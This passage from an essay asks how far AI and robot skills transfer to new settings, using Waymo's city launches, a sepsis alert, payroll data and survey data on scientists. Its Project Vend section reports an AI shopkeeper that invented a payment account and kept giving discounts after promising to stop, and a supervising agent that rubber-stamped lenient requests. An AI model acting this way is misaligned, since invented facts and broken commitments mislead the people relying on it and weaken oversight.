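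Version (a), that the learner must act in person, is therefore hard to defend even when the robots differ. Version (b) is not affected, because some robot or person had to fold laundry before the model could learn from the recordings. A large fleet makes this kind of learning much faster. If a type of dishwasher rack jammed once in every 1,000 hours of work, one robot working ten hours a day would encounter the problem about once in 100 days. A fleet of 1,000 robots would encounter it about ten times a day, and all of them could have the solution by the following week.

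The fleet helps much less with a rack that jams because its owner once bent it. Unless the owner mentions the bend, only the robot in that kitchen can detect it, and the information wouldn't help the other 999. Even the eight identical robots in ENPIRE moved somewhat differently, so a policy that was perfect on one might not be perfect on another.

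## AI systems and workers outside the laboratory

Cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, share what they learn, but each has to work on the streets of a particular city. Waymo's launches in new cities therefore give some idea of how far driving skill carries over from one city to the next. This evidence is uncontrolled, because Waymo chooses the cities, improves its software between launches and often has to wait for regulators. The evidence from shops run by AI, hospital software and company payrolls is also uncontrolled.

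### A taxi fleet in a new city

When Waymo enters a new city, people drive its cars first. In Sacramento this began in February 2026, and Waymo (2026) describes it as a way to familiarise its system with the city. These drives also help build a detailed map of lanes, kerbs and signs that every car in the fleet can use. Next, the cars drive themselves with a trained specialist on board. Waymo (2025) says it compares their driving with a proven baseline, looks for anything peculiar to the city, and refines the software "as needed". The cars then drive without the specialist, and some time later the public can ride in them.

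Waymo's map is another example of version (b) of the claim, because it is a record of local detail that a few people collect by driving the streets and thousands of cars then use. Waymo also doesn't need the knowledge that made the most difference to new taxi drivers in New York, which was where to find the next passenger, because its passengers book through an app.

Waymo now prepares for service in a new city much faster than it once did. In Phoenix, about four and a half years passed between the first tests in 2016 and the opening of a driverless service to everyone in October 2020. In Miami, where Waymo had done some tests in 2019, its cars returned early in 2025, drove with nobody at the wheel in November, and took their first public riders in January 2026. Within the same few weeks, Waymo began driverless operations in Miami and announced them for Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando.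 *Waymo Self-Driving Taxis Will Hit 12 U.S. Cities By 2026* (Levin, 2025) describes the rollout as slow at first and now happening all at once. Quartz reports a further expansion to San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver in July 2026, with no date yet for public rides.

The time Waymo needs to launch in a new city may have fallen because most of what its cars learned in Phoenix and San Francisco also holds in Miami, but it could also have fallen without any such transfer. If every city required a million miles of supervised driving, twenty cars that each covered 150 miles a day would need 11 months, and two hundred cars would need 33 days. Waymo is far larger than it was in 2016, and it may also have chosen easier cities. The five in its November 2025 announcement are all in Florida and Texas, where it doesn't have to deal with much snow. The number of supervised miles before each launch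 and the number of software changes each city required would be much better evidence of transfer than the number of months.

Driving in snow is a good example of experience that is general rather than local. The Robot Report pointed out in 2025 that none of the places where Waymo operated without drivers got regular heavy snow. To prepare for Denver, the company trained in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York, evidently expecting what the cars learned there to apply in Colorado. Part of the problem was hardware, so Waymo added heating elements and a cleaning system to keep snow off the sensors. The company also treats a new model of vehicle as a new setting, even on familiar streets, and puts specialists back in the cars when it adopts one, as it did with a Hyundai in 2026.

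Launch dates also depend on politics. According to Axios' *The potential roadblocks to Waymo's national rollout* (2025), Waymo may have underestimated political and regulatory obstacles in at least half a dozen of its target cities. New York, for example, allowed it to test only a limited number of cars, with safety drivers, in parts of Manhattan and Brooklyn. A late launch there would be weak evidence of how well the cars drive.

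The cars also make mistakes that are not about local detail. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars in Austin had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. The duty to stop for a school bus is in every American driver's handbook, and Waymo could program that rule into a car that has never been to Austin. Applying the rule to a real bus with flashing lights, at an awkward angle and in traffic, was evidently harder, and the problem was discovered because the cars were on the road. It was a failure of perception or judgement, and a correction should work in every city.

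By 2026 Waymo's fleet had driven 270 million miles without a driver, and the company estimates that at least 841 people avoided injury as a result. That estimate depends on how many injuries human drivers would have caused on the same roads at the same times, which nobody can observe directly. Still, a system that had to learn each city from scratch could hardly have expanded like this. Most of the skill of driving in one American city seems to transfer to others, and a map and some months of supervised driving can supply the local part.

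### An AI shopkeeper

Running a shop is harder to map in advance, because much depends on what customers want and will pay. In the first phase of *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The model's instructions included some local facts, such as how many products fit in each slot of the shop's machine. In *Project Vend*, Willison lists the model's tools, which included web search, a way to keep notes, a channel for talking to customers, and control over prices.

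The shop lost money. Its best-known errors had different causes:

| Error | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Sold tungsten cubes for less than they cost | Quoted prices without checking costs |
| Did not take up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost about $15 online | Poor judgement |
| Told customers to pay into an account that did not exist | Invented a fact |
| Charged $3 for a drink that staff could get free from a fridge nearby | Missing local fact, then poor judgement |
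| Gave staff a 25% discount when nearly all its customers were staff | Poor judgement |

The free cola in a fridge a few steps away is the clearest example of a local fact the model lacked, since nobody could have deduced it from general knowledge. But the model didn't act on this fact even after a customer supplied it, and kept selling the drink at the same price. When someone pointed out that the staff discount was absurd, the model agreed and announced that it would stop, but it was offering discounts again within days.

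Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the account of the second phase, reports that newer Claude models took over the shop, with better web browsing, customer records, and a stock list showing what each item had cost. Anthropic also required the model to look up the price and delivery time before replying to a product request. Previously, it had tended to quote a low price and an optimistic date. The Decoder reports that the shop became profitable after these software improvements and the additional bureaucracy.

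The stock list and the procedure addressed the model's habit of selling items, such as the tungsten cubes, without knowing their cost. They did less to curb its tendency to please customers. Anthropic added a second AI agent as chief executive to supervise the one running the shop, but the second agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The second agent was also a Claude model, so it probably had the same weakness.

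Some of the later errors were about facts that anyone can look up. The shopkeeper supported a contract to buy onions at a price fixed in advance, until a staff member mentioned that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. It also offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Neither rule is specific to the office, and both were very likely in the model's training data, but it failed to use them when they were relevant.

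Few of the known errors therefore came from a lack of experience with this particular shop. But experience did help the recovery, because Anthropic's staff had to watch a month of mistakes before they knew which procedure to write. The staff, not the model, learned the lesson and wrote it down as a rule.

We can't tell how much each change contributed, because the model, the tools, the procedures and the staffing all changed, and no shop paired the old model with the new tools or the new model with the old ones. Testing those two combinations would show how much of the gain came from better reasoning and how much from better equipment. Many of the customers also worked on AI and enjoyed tricking the shopkeeper, so it had to resist more manipulation than it would in an ordinary shop and served fewer people who only wanted to buy a drink.

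### A sepsis warning away from home

Hospitals provide more direct evidence of what happens when software moves to a new site. Narayanan and Kapoor's sepsis example is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic, which supplies medical records systems to many American hospitals. Wong and colleagues tested it in 2021 on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured its accuracy by the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't, which would be 0.5 for guessing. Epic had reported figures between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

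About 66 of every 1,000 hospital stays involved sepsis. At the usual setting, the tool raised an alarm in about 181 of those 1,000 stays. Only 22 of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so it missed the other 44 cases.

The drop from about 0.8 to 0.63 does not isolate the effect of local detail in medicine, because Wong and colleagues changed more than the hospital. They also used their own definition of when sepsis begins and counted only scores from before that moment. A later study at the same university suggests that timing matters a great deal. Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that the tool's accuracy was 0.87 when they used scores from the whole hospital stay, and 0.62 when they used only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they used only scores from before the first sign that doctors suspected an infection, such as an order for a blood culture, its accuracy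 was close to that of guessing. All three results come from one hospital. The tool apparently relied on signs of the doctors' suspicions in the record, so it was least useful when nobody yet suspected an infection.

According to STAT, a medical news outlet, Epic revised the model in 2022, made it rely less on orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. Whether such local training helps depends on what is wrong, and sometimes adjusting a single number is enough. Suppose a score means a 50% risk in a hospital where 10% of patients have the disease. In a hospital where only 2% have it, and nothing else differs, the same score means a risk of about 16%. The second hospital can correct for this by changing the alarm threshold, without retraining the model.

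Other differences require more data. If nurses on one ward take temperatures every four hours, and nurses on another take them only when they are worried, a missing reading means something different on each ward. Software can learn this from local records. Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022) compared three ways of using a COVID-19 screening program in four English hospital groups: as it was, with only its threshold adjusted for the new site, or with further training on the new site's records. All three were good enough to be clinically useful, and further training did best. The program was for a different disease and they tested it on past records, so the result doesn't show that a retrained sepsis alarm would save lives.

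Local training can't repair the fault that Kamran and colleagues found. Doctors in every hospital order blood cultures when they suspect sepsis, so a program trained on any hospital's records can learn to copy their suspicions. More local experience would then make the program appear to do better when the hospital tests it on similar records, without making it more useful.

### Young workers on the payroll

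If AI systems are better at what people learn from books than at what they learn on the job, they should affect beginners first, because beginners have mostly book-learning to offer. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for this effect in records from ADP, an American payroll company. Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They rank occupations by how many of the tasks involved a language model could help with or take over, and call the highest-ranked occupations exposed.

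Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed occupations grew.

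In an earlier version of the paper, which Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes, Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggested that AI replaces book-learning but is less able to replace "the idiosyncratic tips and tricks that accumulate with experience". In the 2026 version they test this idea by scoring each occupation on codified and tacit knowledge. The codified score is based mainly on how much formal education the job requires, and the tacit score mainly on how much work experience and on-the-job training it requires. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations with high codified scores, and employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations with high tacit scores.

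The second finding is more robust because it holds when the researchers account for the share of graduates in each occupation. The first does not, which is unsurprising because the codified score largely measures education. Both scores describe occupations rather than what individual workers know, and jobs that require long experience may be growing for reasons unrelated to AI.

Allowing for education also weakens the main result. The table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, for workers aged 22 to 25, using firms with records back to 2018:

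| What the researchers allow for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Working from home | 15.2 points |
| Share of graduates | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

The last gap could be due to chance. How to interpret the fall from 18 points to 9 depends on why one thinks graduates' prospects got worse. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. But if the cause was something else, such as poor schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is closer to the truth.

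Young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI did unusually well early in the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on those in the least exposed by the middle of 2020. They have since lost about 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the first 13 points of that loss to the end of the boom, which leaves 17 to explain. The boom had ended by late 2022, but the decline continued for more than three years afterwards, so a simple return to normal doesn't account for it.

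Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was also much larger in ADP's payroll records, at 13 points, than in the Census Bureau's national survey, where it was about 2 points and could have been zero. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources give similar gaps of 23 and 21 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young workers doing better in exposed jobs. The payroll figure therefore probably describes young office workers fairly well, but not young people in general.

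In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. This is compatible with the ADP payroll data. Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the ADP sample fell by only about 2%, because growth in occupations less exposed to AI made up for most of the losses. Many young people may therefore have taken different jobs instead of becoming unemployed.

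*AI, work from home, and the young-graduate job market* (Tedeschi, 2026) suggests that AI alone may not explain young graduates' difficulties in finding work. Employment rates since December 2019 have fallen slightly more for young people without a degree than for young graduates, although those without a degree are less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. Tedeschi thinks working from home is part of the reason for graduates' difficulties. The payroll results mostly hold after adjusting for working from home, but Lambert and Schindler, who used online profiles and job advertisements, found that this adjustment greatly weakened the link with AI. If employers find beginners less attractive because they can't learn by sitting beside a colleague, tacit knowledge would still matter, but AI would not be the cause of their difficulties.

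Even if AI is the main cause, a lack of tacit knowledge may not explain the effect on young workers. The decline came from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving or losing their jobs. A firm that needs fewer people will often stop recruiting before it dismisses anyone, and this hurts the young most, whatever they know, because they are looking for a first job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap also appears in jobs that don't require a degree, where young people start work earlier and depend less on being hired at 22. In those jobs, though, the gap extends to workers up to the age of 30, and the researchers suggest that experience may protect people without degrees less well.

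A cleaner test would follow people who change careers at 45, who lack the new occupation's tacit knowledge but are not young. If employers are turning workers away for their inexperience, career changers should be losing ground in exposed occupations as fast as recent graduates are. The customer support assistant also complicates the theory, because it seems to have used a record of the best workers' chats to reproduce what people learn from experience. What AI can replace may depend less on whether people learn the work from books or through practice than on whether anybody recorded it.

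### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

AI may have sped up the reasoning in scientific research while leaving the interaction with the world much as it was. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 637 American and British scientists, who said that using AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said the main obstacle to their research had moved to a later stage over the past two years.

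A backlog can grow without experiments becoming slower. If a laboratory thinks of four ideas a month and tests four, its backlog is stable. If AI helps it think of six while it still tests four, it will have 24 more untested ideas after a year. It will make discoveries faster only if the six include better ideas to test than the four did. Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that nearly a quarter of the scientists surveyed named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, as did about a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering. Most therefore named something else. The survey is consistent with a backlog growing in this way, but it does not show what limits testing.

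Where experiments are the constraint, the reason may be a lack of time or equipment rather than experience. An expert biologist with a long queue of hypotheses knows how to test them but doesn't have enough hours or machines. This limit differs from the one that stopped many novices from assembling DNA. The Stanford researcher James Zou told Hall that the experiments laboratories can automate are still mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

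Checking takes time as well. Of the scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of that time checking the output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Mathematicians can check a proof against formal rules at their desks, but a biologist who wants to check a prediction about what a protein does has to run the experiment, making the protein and testing it. This probably helps explain why AI has transformed mathematics sooner than medicine.

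All these figures are self-reported, and people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. The software developers in METR's trial believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster, although it had slowed them down. So the seven hours should be treated as an impression. The respondents also came from online panels, which may overrepresent frequent AI users. The survey had no comparison group of scientists without AI, so backlogs may have grown for another reason, such as funding cuts. Scientists can look at their list of untried ideas, so they are probably better at judging whether it has grown than how many hours a tool has saved. The direction of their answers is therefore more trustworthy than the amounts.

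In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages, which agrees with the survey's finding that AI mostly helps with desk work. Scientists followed up on the answers after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request called for greater expertise. But these scientists had all signed up for a ChatGPT plan, and the messages don't record what happened at the bench afterwards.

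Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not examine the quality of the hypotheses waiting to be tested, though he suspects that many are worth considering. If most of them are poor, a better reasoner could shorten the queue by discarding them, and the shortage of experiments would be less serious than it looks. Only more experiments will help if most are good. A funder could find out by paying to test a hundred hypotheses chosen at random from the backlogs of willing laboratories.
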